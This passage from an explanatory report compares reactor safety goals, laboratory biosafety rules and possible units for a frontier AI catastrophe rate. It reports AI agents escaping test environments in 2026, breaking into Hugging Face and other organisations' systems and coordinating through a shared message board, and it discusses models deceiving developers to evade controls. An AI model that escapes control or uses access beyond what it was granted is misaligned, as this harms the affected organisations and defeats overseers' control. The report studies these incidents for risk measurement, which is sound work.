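This does not answer Fischhoff's complaint that a precise figure can mislead. A range would meet much of it, if the analyst shows which inputs make the range wide and whether the decision changes within it. Ritterson and Casagrande themselves want absolute estimates once the data exist, because without them the gain-of-function debate got stuck on what level of risk was acceptable. The public still sees little of the government's reasoning. In January 2026 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, urged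 the health department in *High Risk Research* to publish more about how it assesses and reduces the risks of such research.

Casagrande's team has since begun to measure human error directly, by watching how often people in clinics and simulators spill things or skip a step. This is practical, whereas counting infections is not, because an error probability of 0.5% can be estimated to within about 30% from some 8,600 observed actions. Estimating an infection rate of 0.15% with the same precision would take nearly 29,000 laboratory-years, or almost 400 years of records from Canada's 73 licences for the most dangerous pathogens.

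## How regulators set limits using these rates

For decades, American reactor regulation had no stated level of acceptable risk. A 1954 law required "adequate protection" of the public and left regulators to decide what that meant. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes several attempts to set a numerical level. In 1976, for example, the agency's safety advisory committee proposed a limit of one serious accident per million reactor-years, where "serious" meant about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. After Three Mile Island, two official inquiries told the NRC to state its safety objectives more clearly, and in 1986 it adopted a policy on safety goals.

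### From a risk of death to a core damage benchmark

The 1986 policy sets two numerical objectives for the risk to people who live near a plant. For an average person within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of dying from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of dying of cancer caused by the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying of cancer from other causes. An industry method that the NRC endorsed in 2020 converts these objectives into 5 early deaths per 10 million people per year and 2 cancer deaths per million people per year. Those figures imply annual background risks of about 5 in 10,000 for fatal accidents and 2 in 1,000 for fatal cancers.

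Checking a plant against these objectives directly requires a Level 3 assessment, which few plants have. The NRC therefore uses two stand-ins that are easier to calculate: a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for the cancer objective, and a large early release frequency of 1 in 100,000 for the early-death objective. The link is a single multiplication. A plant exactly at the release benchmark meets the early-death objective if

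0.00001 × P(death after a release) ≤ 0.0000005

so an average person within a mile must have no more than a 5% chance of early death when such a release happens. The same calculation for core damage allows a 2% chance of a fatal cancer within ten miles.

An earlier stand-in for the health objectives failed because it was too strict. The 1986 policy suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define the term. The staff worked on a definition until 1993, when they concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the commissioners let them stop.

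The current benchmarks are used often, but a plant that exceeds the one for core damage frequency is not automatically breaking any rule. In 1990 the commissioners called 1 in 10,000 a useful benchmark for core damage, but said risk assessments were still too uncertain to base licensing standards on. In 2001 they declined to issue a revised policy that would have included both benchmarks.

The health objectives also leave out much of the harm an accident can do. They limit the risk to an individual, so a plant could still meet them if ten times as many people lived around it, even though an accident would kill about ten times as many. They set no limit on contaminated land either. NRC staff pointed out this gap in 1997, in 2000 and after Fukushima, but in 2013 the commissioners chose only to update the agency's cost-benefit guidance.

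### The British levels

In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014) set pairs of risk levels. A new facility should not exceed the upper level, and inspectors normally stop asking for improvements below the lower one. Even below the lower level, the operator has a legal duty to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

For any one person outside the site, the levels for accidental death from radiation are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per year, counting accidents at all of the site's facilities. A second pair of levels covers accidents anywhere on the site that would eventually kill 100 or more people. These should happen less than once in 100,000 years at the upper level and less than once in 10 million years at the lower. Unlike the American objectives, this second pair becomes harder to meet as more people move in nearby.

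The British upper level for risk to a person and the American benchmark for core damage are both 1 in 10,000 per year, but they differ greatly in strictness. An American plant that was at its benchmark and just met the cancer objective would expose its neighbours to a risk of 2 in a million per year, one-fiftieth of the British upper level.

### Why a difference is easier to trust than a total

Plant owners often ask the NRC for permission to make a change, such as how often they test a valve. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) compares the plant's calculated risk before and after the change. The next table gives its guidelines per reactor-year.

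| Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency | NRC's normal response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million ("very small") | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers the change without requiring a calculated total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Considers it only if the plant's total is below the benchmark |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in a million | Does not normally consider it |

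Suppose the plant in the earlier blackout example has four diesel generators and its owner wants to retire one. With 5% of generator failures due to shared causes, core damage from a blackout would rise from 7.5 to 7.8 per million reactor-years. The exact increase is

0.03 × 0.1 × (0.0475³ − 0.0475⁴) ≈ 0.00000031

or 0.31 in a million, which the guide would class as very small. The shared failures, which dominate both totals, do not appear in this calculation because they disable three generators as surely as four. If they were twice as common, the totals would be about 15.0 and 15.3, and the increase would still be 0.31. A tsunami that the analysts had forgotten would also cancel out if it flooded every generator. This is why Siu and colleagues consider a change in core damage frequency less sensitive to many uncertainties than the frequency itself.

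Other errors remain after the subtraction. The difference is proportional to both the frequency of losing outside power and the chance of not restoring it in time. If these were 0.05 and 0.3 instead of 0.03 and 0.1, the increase would be 1.5 in a million, and the owner would have to show that the plant's total was below the benchmark. Errors about the retired generator matter even more, so the comparison is trustworthy only if the model is accurate about the equipment the owner wants to change. Suppose the generator stands in a separate building, and there is a 0.0005 chance that a single cause disables the other three but not this one. Retiring it would then add another 1.5 in a million, about five times the original estimate.

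Small increases can also accumulate. About 33 changes like this one would add 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, even though each alone would count as very small. The guide therefore tells owners and regulators to track the combined effect.

The NRC also considers the change in core damage frequency when deciding whether to require plants to improve. Unless adequate protection is at stake, a new requirement must bring a substantial increase in safety and justify its cost. A cut of at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year clearly counts as substantial, and smaller cuts can qualify, depending partly on how well the containment would hold. A typical American plant has an estimated frequency of 1 in 20,000, so even eliminating the risk would not achieve a cut of 1 in 10,000. A low estimate therefore helps protect a plant's owner from new requirements.

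### Decisions that use more than the number

The NRC calls its decisions "risk-informed", meaning that a risk assessment is one of several grounds for them. It would not let the owner retire the generator solely because the increase was 0.31 in a million. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) contrasts risk-informed regulation with deterministic regulation, which assesses safety without considering how likely an event is.

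According to the NRC guide, a change must also comply with existing regulations or have an exemption, preserve safety margins and be monitored afterwards. It must be consistent with defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any one. Regulators value these layers partly because they may stop accidents that nobody has modelled. Whatever the calculated increase from retiring the generator, they would ask whether the remaining three were independent and different enough from each other. The guide also says that analysts cannot yet calculate the effect of a badly run organisation, which could weaken every layer.

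The boundaries in the table are deliberately blurred, so regulators can reject an increase of 0.9 in a million or approve one of 1.1. The review becomes more intensive as the result approaches a boundary.

Risk assessments have led to both stricter and looser rules. Siu and colleagues report that these assessments prompted the 1988 requirement for plants to withstand a station blackout for a specified time. The assessments also led the NRC to relax some requirements for controlling combustible gas, because the required equipment would not have helped in the accidents that contributed most to the risk.

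### Part 53

Core damage frequency suits water-cooled reactors with solid fuel, but is hard to apply to a design whose fuel is already liquid. In March 2026 the NRC finalised Part 53, a set of licensing rules for new reactors of any type. The rules took effect on 29 April, though applicants can still use the older ones, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

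The main requirement on risk is in section 53.220, *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* (eCFR). It covers events other than the standard accidents that a plant's safety equipment must be designed to handle. The applicant must show that equipment, staff and programmes can deal with these events and provide defence in depth. The analysis must also include comprehensive measures of the risk to the public. A later section (reproduced on CustomsMobile) requires designers to define what each safety-significant feature must do to meet these criteria. The risk analysis therefore helps determine the design, whereas at older plants it often came after the plant was built. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* advises applicants to start their risk assessments early, because delays could cancel out the time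 the new process is meant to save.

Early drafts of the rule would have turned the two health objectives, set as goals in 1986, into binding limits. Section 53.220 instead refers to comprehensive risk measures in general. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that officials changed a proposal on health objectives in response to comments and expanded the language on alternative approaches to risk. During the rulemaking, NRC staff had developed one such alternative for reactors whose worst plausible accident would expose people nearby to very little radiation. A full probabilistic assessment of such a reactor would cost a great deal and could hardly change the decision.

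This flexibility makes designs harder to compare. People now rank reactors by core damage frequency, but they can't rank two reactors whose applicants use different risk measures. However, a single measure would give a misleading ranking if it did not fit one of the designs.

### Laboratories have no equivalent limit

The main American, British and Canadian rules for laboratories set no limit on escapes per laboratory-year. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2020), which many countries use as a guide, doesn't set one either. It tells laboratories to rate the likelihood and consequences of an accident in words, and to add precautions until the remaining risk is acceptable. Each institution or national authority decides what is acceptable.

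Laboratory regulators specify precautions for each biosafety level, including cabinets, ventilation, protective clothing and training, rather than a maximum escape rate. Some requirements are numerical, such as the American biosafety manual's description of high-efficiency air filters as capturing at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across. Like a reliability requirement for one reactor pump, that figure applies to a single component and does not limit how often workers go home infected. Licences, inspections and incident reports show whether a laboratory follows the rules, but not whether the rules keep escapes below any particular rate.

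American policy on the most dangerous pathogen research also relies on judgment. A 2024 policy required funding agencies to weigh the risks and benefits of experiments that might make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic. In May 2025 an executive order paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and directed the White House science office to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The order defines this research by what an experiment might do, such as make a pathogen spread more easily or help it evade immunity, and sets no probability of escape above which a project must stop.

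A laboratory limit copied from reactor regulation would be hard to enforce with present data. If a regulator allowed one escape per 10,000 laboratory-years, a group of 100 laboratories would need about 300 years without an escape to show with 95% confidence that it complied. A model could estimate the rate sooner, but published estimates for well-protected laboratories differ by more than a factor of 100, so whether a laboratory passed would depend on which model the regulator chose. Limits on more frequent events, such as unreported exposures or failed equipment tests, would be easier to check.

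### Whether limits distort the estimates

A limit gives the people who calculate a rate a reason to want a low answer, and they can get one without falsifying anything, by correcting only the overestimates. Suppose an assessment has ten accident sequences, each estimated at 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, for a total of 1 in 10,000. Five of the true frequencies are 50% lower than estimated and the other five are 50% higher, so the total is right. If the reactor's owner corrects only the first five, the reported total falls to 0.75 in 10,000, which is 25% too low even though each correction is accurate.

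The Union of Concerned Scientists describes a case that could fit this pattern. The Sequoyah and Watts Bar nuclear plants in Tennessee have the same design and owner, but an accident at Watts Bar was first calculated to be about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah. After recalculation, it was twice as likely. The second estimate is more believable because the plants are so similar, and the first may have contained mistakes. But we don't know whether anyone would have searched as hard for mistakes if the first calculations had shown Watts Bar to be 13 times safer.

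Estimates for the wider fleet are also ambiguous. The highest recent plant estimate that Siu and colleagues collected is about the same as the benchmark. Owners of plants with estimates above the benchmark may have improved the plants, or they may have refined the calculations until the estimates fell. Most of the estimates came from requests to change a licence, which owners with high estimates had less reason to submit.

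The federal study of the planned Kansas laboratory estimated a 70% chance of a release, which caused alarm in Congress. Two years later, after design improvements, a new version put the chance at 0.11%. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, reviewed the new version in 2012 and found that questionable assumptions had made the estimate artificially low.

Reactor regulators have several defences against this. The NRC expects assessments to follow a technical standard written by two engineering societies and to go through peer review. Owners must test reasonable alternatives to their main assumptions, especially those that would push the result over a guideline. The NRC also has its own risk models of American plants, so it can compare an owner's estimate with one from analysts who don't benefit from a low total. These checks work well against an unusual assumption that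 favours the owner, but less well against an optimistic one that the whole profession shares.

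## Which exposure unit could carry a frontier AI catastrophe rate

A regulator who had a catastrophe rate per training run or per developer-year could multiply it by next year's activity to get next year's risk, as Rasmussen's team could for a fleet of reactors. This works only if analysts agree on which event they are counting and twice as many units carry about twice the risk. The units must be similar enough to pool, which was already a problem for reactors of different designs. Analysts also need to know how often units fail together, and the rate must change slowly enough for past years to be a guide to future ones.

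### What counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on frontier AI, contains one definition of a catastrophe. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model must also have contributed materially to the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

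Such thresholds can change quickly. New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended version uses California's definition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). An expert survey described in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* used a much higher threshold of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts".

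A million deaths is 20,000 times California's threshold of 50 casualties. The rate for the larger event would be 20,000 times lower if the frequency of disasters fell in proportion to their size, but only about 140 times lower if it fell with the square root of their size. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing which pattern applies. The survey's "intangible impacts" make a rate even harder to estimate, because two analysts could study the same year and disagree about whether it contained a catastrophe.

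It can also be unclear whether AI caused the event. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests borrowing the legal test of whether the harm would have happened but for the model, but investigators often can't tell. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the common databases of software vulnerabilities don't usually record whether AI played a part. SB 53 also excludes harm from information that was publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. An attack could therefore be left out of the count even if another with the same death toll was included. Core damage doesn't raise this problem, because it always happens in a reactor.

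Human extinction is a much clearer event, but its rate can only come from a model or from judgment, not from counting. Anyone alive to compile the record will find zero extinctions in it, whatever the true rate was.

Loss of control resembles core damage because both are intermediate steps that could happen many times without a disaster. This makes loss of control easier to count than catastrophes, but it has no agreed definition. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An analyst who counts any escape from a developer's controls would record one event, while an analyst using SB 53's definition of a catastrophe would record none.

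### The same risk in five units

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI industry has an expected 0.01 catastrophes this year. An analyst can divide this by the number of developers, training runs, released models, years of deployment or queries (single requests to a model). All five rates describe this year equally well, but they give different forecasts once the industry changes. In the next table, the number of developers stays the same while customers send five times as many queries.

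| Exposure unit | Units this year | Catastrophes per unit | Units next year | Expected catastrophes next year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Developer-year | 8 | 0.00125 | 8 | 0.010 |
| Released model | 10 | 0.001 | 12 | 0.012 |
| Training run | 20 | 0.0005 | 30 | 0.015 |
| Year of one model's deployment | 40 | 0.00025 | 80 | 0.020 |
| Query | 1 trillion | 1 in 100 trillion | 5 trillion | 0.050 |

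The highest forecast is five times the lowest. A record without catastrophes can't show which forecast is right, so choosing a unit requires an argument about how the harm would happen.

Queries are the easiest unit to reject. A group designing a weapon might send thousands of queries to several companies' models over several months, and no single query would be the cause. An AI agent, a system that works through many steps on its own, might do great damage after one instruction. If millions more people started asking for recipes, the number of queries would rise but the danger would hardly change.

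A year of one model's deployment looks most like a reactor-year. But a reactor has a fixed power rating, while a deployed model may have a thousand users or a hundred million. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that what a frontier system can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the other systems it interacts with. A developer can change all of these mid-year. Analysts could weight each year by the computing power spent on running the model, which would at least account for the number of copies. This works for models on a company's own servers, but not for models whose weights, the numerical parameters set by training, are free to download, because nobody knows how many copies are running.

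Released models are easy to count, since SB 53 requires a public report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, but this count excludes models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face intrusion mainly to a research model it had not released, so a rate per released model would have included no exposure from that model.

### Training runs

Koessler and colleagues argue that much of the risk could come from a small number of decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. This makes the training run an attractive unit. A company can cancel or postpone a run, and a regulator can ask for an estimate before it begins.

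Koessler and colleagues also compare aviation's limits per flight-hour with nuclear limits per reactor-year, and suggest that 12 months might suit AI because it fits the business cycle. These two ideas come close to a rate per training run and a rate per developer-year. But the 12 months is a window in which harm has to occur, not a unit of exposure. A flight-hour is both, because planes crash while they are flying. The harm from a training run may come years after the run ends, when customers misuse the model, thieves steal it or outsiders copy it. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a 12-month window could leave out a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

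The length of the window for counting catastrophes can affect the rate per training run more than anything that happens during training. Suppose each finished run adds an expected 0.001 catastrophes a year (an invented figure) for as long as people use the model. The rate per run is then one in 1,000 with a one-year window and one in 100 with a ten-year window. If the developer publishes the weights, the window has no natural end date.

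Runs are also hard to count. SB 53 counts the computing operations used in the original run, later fine-tuning and other modifications toward its threshold of 10²⁶. That is sensible for deciding which models the law covers, but it doesn't establish whether a model and six modified versions count as one run or seven.

### Developer-years

A developer-year covers all of a company's runs and releases in a year, its internal use of models and its protection of stored weights. It also fits existing reporting law. Large developers in California must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. New York has a similar requirement, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The California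 law doesn't require these summaries to include a probability, but a company that calculated one could report it on the same schedule.

Developer-years are hard to compare because each one covers more AI activity than the last. If a company's computing power quadruples each year and the risk grows in proportion, the fourth year carries 64 times the risk of the first and 75% of the four-year total. An analyst could convert each year into first-year equivalents, as Raju converted foreign reactor-years into French ones. But this conversion needs a measure that tracks risk, and Koessler and colleagues call training compute a very imperfect proxy for it. For example, training compute doesn't reflect how much freedom the company gives its agents.

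The number of developers also depends on the definition. Under SB 53, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From January 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update such definitions. Lowering the revenue threshold would add developer-years without increasing the danger.

Openly released weights cause a different error. If a developer publishes a model's weights and then shuts down, it contributes no more developer-years, but other people can keep using the model. Any catastrophe they caused with it would still count in the numerator, so the rate per developer-year would rise even if the remaining companies were no more dangerous than before.

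### Copies that fail together

A million copies of one model might each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of a serious failure. If the copies fail independently, about one fails each year, and the developer can learn from it. If the whole risk comes from a single shared flaw, there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that all the copies fail together, and otherwise none do. The rate per copy is the same in both cases, so an analyst who knew only that rate could not tell a steady series of small accidents from a very rare catastrophe.

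Reactor analysts faced the same problem at sites with two reactors, where they had to estimate how likely the second was to fail with the first. The July incident suggests that failures of AI agents can be strongly linked. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that around 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents shared weaknesses and, unlike reactors, also communicated with each other, so it would make no sense to treat them as 700 independent failures.

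Safeguards can fail together too. According to Jackson and colleagues, a model's abilities tend to rise together, so a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. A model capable enough to get past one safeguard is more likely to get past the next. Most current risk models nevertheless treat the probabilities of getting past each safeguard as independent, which is the mistake General Electric made with its reactor subsystems in 1966.

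Rates for different developers may not sum to the total rate. Suppose terrorists need help from either of two companies' models to carry out an attack, and the chance of an attack is 1% per year. If one company withdrew its model, the terrorists would use the other, so the risk would still be 1%. The but-for test therefore assigns no risk to either company, although removing both models would eliminate the 1%. Assigning 1% to each company would count the same attack twice. This doesn't happen with reactors, because closing one plant doesn't make core damage at another more likely. Koessler and colleagues see a related danger, that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

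### Forty developer-years without a catastrophe

Suppose that eight developers have each worked for five years without a catastrophe, which gives 40 developer-years and no events. (The numbers are only illustrative.) The 95% upper limit on the rate is

3 / 40 = 0.075

or 7.5% per developer-year. For all eight developers, this is an expected 0.6 catastrophes a year, or a 45% chance of at least one. The record rules out only an industry more dangerous than that. Treating the industry as one unit with five years of experience gives 3/5, which is also 0.6 a year. Dividing the industry into eight companies produces more units but no more information about the total.

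Bayesian updating gives a lower figure, but the prior supplies much of it. A common choice for rare events is the Jeffreys prior, which gives low rates more weight than a flat prior does. In this case it amounts to adding half an event to the count:

(0 + 0.5) / 40 = 0.0125

or an average of 1.25% per developer-year. The flat prior that Raju used for reactors would add a whole event and give 2.5%. With the Jeffreys prior, there is a 5% chance that the rate is below 0.005% and a 5% chance that it is above 4.8%, so the range spans a factor of about 1,000.

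The record of 40 developer-years without a catastrophe does little to settle a disagreement over whether the rate is 1% or 0.01% per developer-year. The chance of such a record is 67% at the higher rate and 99.6% at the lower, so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would now give about 60% to the lower one. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, the eight developers would need to operate for 3,750 years without a catastrophe.

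### A risk that grows with each generation

These calculations also assume a constant rate, which is hard to defend for a technology designed to become more capable. Suppose the first generation of models has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the chance triples with each new generation. The sixth generation then has a 2.4% chance, and the chance of at least one catastrophe over all six is about 3.6%. The sixth generation accounts for two-thirds of the expected number of catastrophes. The next table compares this with slower and faster growth from the same starting point.

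| Change in risk per generation | Chance that the first five pass safely | Chance of a catastrophe in the first six | Share of risk from the sixth | Risk of the seventh |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 99.95% | 0.06% | 17% | 0.01% |
| Doubles | 99.7% | 0.6% | 51% | 0.64% |
| Triples | 98.8% | 3.6% | 67% | 7.3% |
| Quadruples | 96.6% | 13.3% | 75% | 41% |

Five generations without a catastrophe would be very likely in every row, so seeing them would barely help an analyst tell which row is right. But the seventh generation's risk is about 4,000 times higher in the last row than in the first. If the risk triples with each generation, it averages 0.6% over the first six, and using that average for the seventh would understate its risk by a factor of 12.

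The risk could also fall if safeguards improved faster than the models' ability to do harm, and nothing in the record excludes this either. Change can be much slower in the reactor industry, where Raju allowed for at most a 50-fold improvement since the first commercial reactors. An AI risk that tripled with each model generation would rise 243-fold from the first generation to the sixth. Jackson and colleagues warn that a gain in capability can also shift the risk suddenly, which a smooth growth factor would miss.

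### Near misses in 2026

Reactor analysts used precursors when accidents were too rare to count. AI developers disclosed several possible precursors in 2026. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems.

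Anthropic also published a denominator, which is unusual. Willison (2026) quotes its count of 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved in the three incidents. This gives

3 / 141,006 ≈ 0.000021

or about one incident in 47,000 runs, with a 95% interval from one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. Counting the six runs separately would double the rate. Four of them affected the same organisation, so an analyst who wants the chance of at least one incident should count them once, like the three reactors at Fukushima.

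This is the rate of break-ins during a particular kind of test, and it doesn't apply to ordinary use. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the denominator contains only runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately run the models without their cyber safeguards, and that a mistake in setting up an outside test environment gave them internet access. The same post mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access. Adding that incident to the other three would mix two kinds of exposure. A separate rate for it would need a denominator from the institute's tests.

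The number of incidents in the numerator depends on how hard people look for them. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents happened in April, but the company found it only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. Mission Local describes further incidents at Meta and the hijacking of a German website in May, which Reuters linked to OpenAI's agents. A company with no known incidents may be safer than these, or it may not have searched its records. Lowenstein Sandler rightly cautions that two companies' disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern for the industry.

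Turning such incidents into a catastrophe rate requires estimating how likely each was to become a catastrophe. Suppose eight developers have six incidents in a year. If each incident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, the rate would be 0.075% per developer-year. At 1 in 10 million, it would be 10,000 times lower. The NRC can calculate such probabilities because it has a model of each plant's remaining safeguards. An AI analyst would need an event tree for what could follow a break-in, including what the agents might do next and who would notice.

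Mission Local reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which carried out the outside investigation of the July incident, studied an 18-day period and agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. OpenAI maintains in its own report that the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. If so, the same sequence would be less likely to become a catastrophe in ordinary use, because it would face another barrier. Independent tests of those guardrails would improve an estimate of the catastrophe rate more than another description of the break-in would.

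The same report lists two earlier warning events, in May and early July. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect incidents in which models gain unauthorised access to become more frequent and more serious as capabilities improve. If they are right, analysts may soon have enough incidents to measure a trend, even if they still can't say how close each one came to disaster.

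### What developers would need to report

California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July incident. A state official told a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Three of the law's four types of reportable incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the incidents at Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger the law either.

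This is like requiring laboratories to report infections but not exposures, and it leaves out most of the evidence. The gap predates the law. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) found that the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports of harm but did not track near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes defining "incident" to include events that could have caused harm but did not. A reporting rule based on that definition would have covered the July intrusion, although regulators would need narrower wording to avoid receiving reports of every trivial fault.

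From January 2027, California must publish an annual summary of the incidents its officials have reviewed, anonymized and combined across companies. The law doesn't require the summary to include any measure of exposure, so if reported incidents rose from five to ten, readers could not tell whether models had become more dangerous, developers had used them twice as much, or staff had searched more carefully.

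Developers could make the counts usable by reporting how many hours their agents worked, whether the agents had internet access, and which safeguards were on. They would also need to report what share of their records they had searched. If a company finds two incidents in a random tenth of its records, the best estimate for the whole is about 20. For each incident, an investigator should record which safeguards failed, what finally stopped the model, and whether the remaining safeguards were independent. A regulator can collect incident reports and a denominator together, as Canada's does for laboratories, though AI companies would probably want some of this information kept confidential.

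### A forecast for one run or one company

The best argument for a rate per run or per developer relies on a forecast instead of the historical average, which NRC staff rejected for the Davis-Besse plant. A developer could estimate the chance that one named model, with stated safeguards, contributes to an SB 53-scale incident within three years of training, and use that estimate to decide whether to begin the run. The forecast doesn't require other runs to be similar or the risk to stay constant from one model to the next. A separate estimate per developer-year would cover theft and internal use, provided the analyst counted each type of harm in only one of the two estimates.

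Koessler and colleagues give practical reasons to want such numbers. A company that expresses biological and cyber risks in the same unit can see where extra safety work would reduce expected harm the most. Setting an acceptable level of risk in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever result it got was acceptable.

However, a forecast for a single run would lack the evidence that made reactor assessments credible. Engineers can test a diesel generator thousands of times, and its failure rate stays much the same. A safeguard that stops today's model may not stop the next one, and human attackers adapt to safeguards. Jackson and colleagues add that reactor methods assume analysts can list the main failure modes in advance, which is much harder for a general-purpose system, and that there are no past catastrophes to check the result against. Readers might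 still trust a figure of 1 in 20,000 per developer-year as much as the same figure per reactor-year.

The case against a historical average is decisive at present, because the units change too fast and the record is too short. A forecast for a named run withstands most of these objections if the company publishes it as a range, states its assumptions, and doesn't let it settle the decision alone. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend that companies use risk estimates to help choose capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and then rely mainly on tests of those abilities.

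## Attempts to put numbers on frontier AI risk

Researchers have tried several ways of estimating the risk from frontier AI, but none gives a rate per training run or per developer-year. The next table shows what each method needs and produces.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack scenario models | Attack records, benchmark scores, expert estimates | A range for expected damage | Dollars per year, for one kind of attack |
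| Risk bands | Assessors' scenarios and evidence | A risk level from 0 to 9 | One AI system over a chosen period |
| Bayesian networks | Test results, incident data, expert estimates | The probability that risk has crossed a threshold | No fixed unit of exposure |
| Rare-output estimation | An AI model and a distribution of inputs | The probability of a specified output | One input |
| Direct forecasts | Expert judgment | A probability or an expected loss | The whole world over a chosen period |

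### Damage from nine kinds of cyberattack

The closest equivalent to a reactor assessment comes from SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack that people could carry out with help from AI. For each kind,

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P(success) × damage per success

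The first two factors give the frequency of attacks, which serves as an initiating-event frequency. The attackers in the next table range from level 1 (hobbyists) to level 5 (the most capable states).

| Attacker level | Target | Attack |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Companies with money or valuable data | Phishing and fraudulent business emails |
| 2 | Companies with money or valuable data | Data theft and extortion with bought passwords |
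| 2 | Companies with money or valuable data | Phishing and software that steals login details |
| 3 | Companies with money or valuable data | Flooding systems with traffic |
| 3 | Small companies | Ransomware |
| 3 | Large companies | Ransomware |
| 4 | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage |
| 4 | Large infrastructure sites | Sabotage |
| 5 | Governments and defence firms | Espionage |

The team combined attackers, targets and methods, then dropped combinations that were unrealistic or nearly identical to another. It also dropped those in which it expected AI to give negligible help. The nine remaining combinations therefore favour attacks in which AI makes a difference, and their combined risk is not the world's total cyber risk.

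To estimate P(success), the analysts split each attack into steps, using a public catalogue of 14 attacker objectives called MITRE ATT&CK. Every step they include has to succeed, so they multiply the probabilities as they would along one path of an event tree. In an invented example, 200 criminal groups each attack ten small companies a year. The attack has four steps with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which gives a 6% chance of success, and each success costs $200,000. The expected damage is

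200 × 10 × 0.06 × $200,000 = $24 million per year

If AI raised the number of attackers, the attempts, the damage and each of the four step probabilities by 20%, the total would rise by a factor of 1.2⁷, or about 3.6, to $86 million. Modest errors in the estimates would compound in the same way.

The baseline figures are for attackers who get no significant help from AI. To estimate how much AI raises these figures, the team uses two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. The experts estimate, for example, how likely the attackers would be to complete a given step if they had an AI model that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. They give a best guess and a range, and the team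 fits a distribution to each answer. Like reactor analysts, the team then combines the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing random values from them many times. This gives a range of annual damage for each benchmark score.

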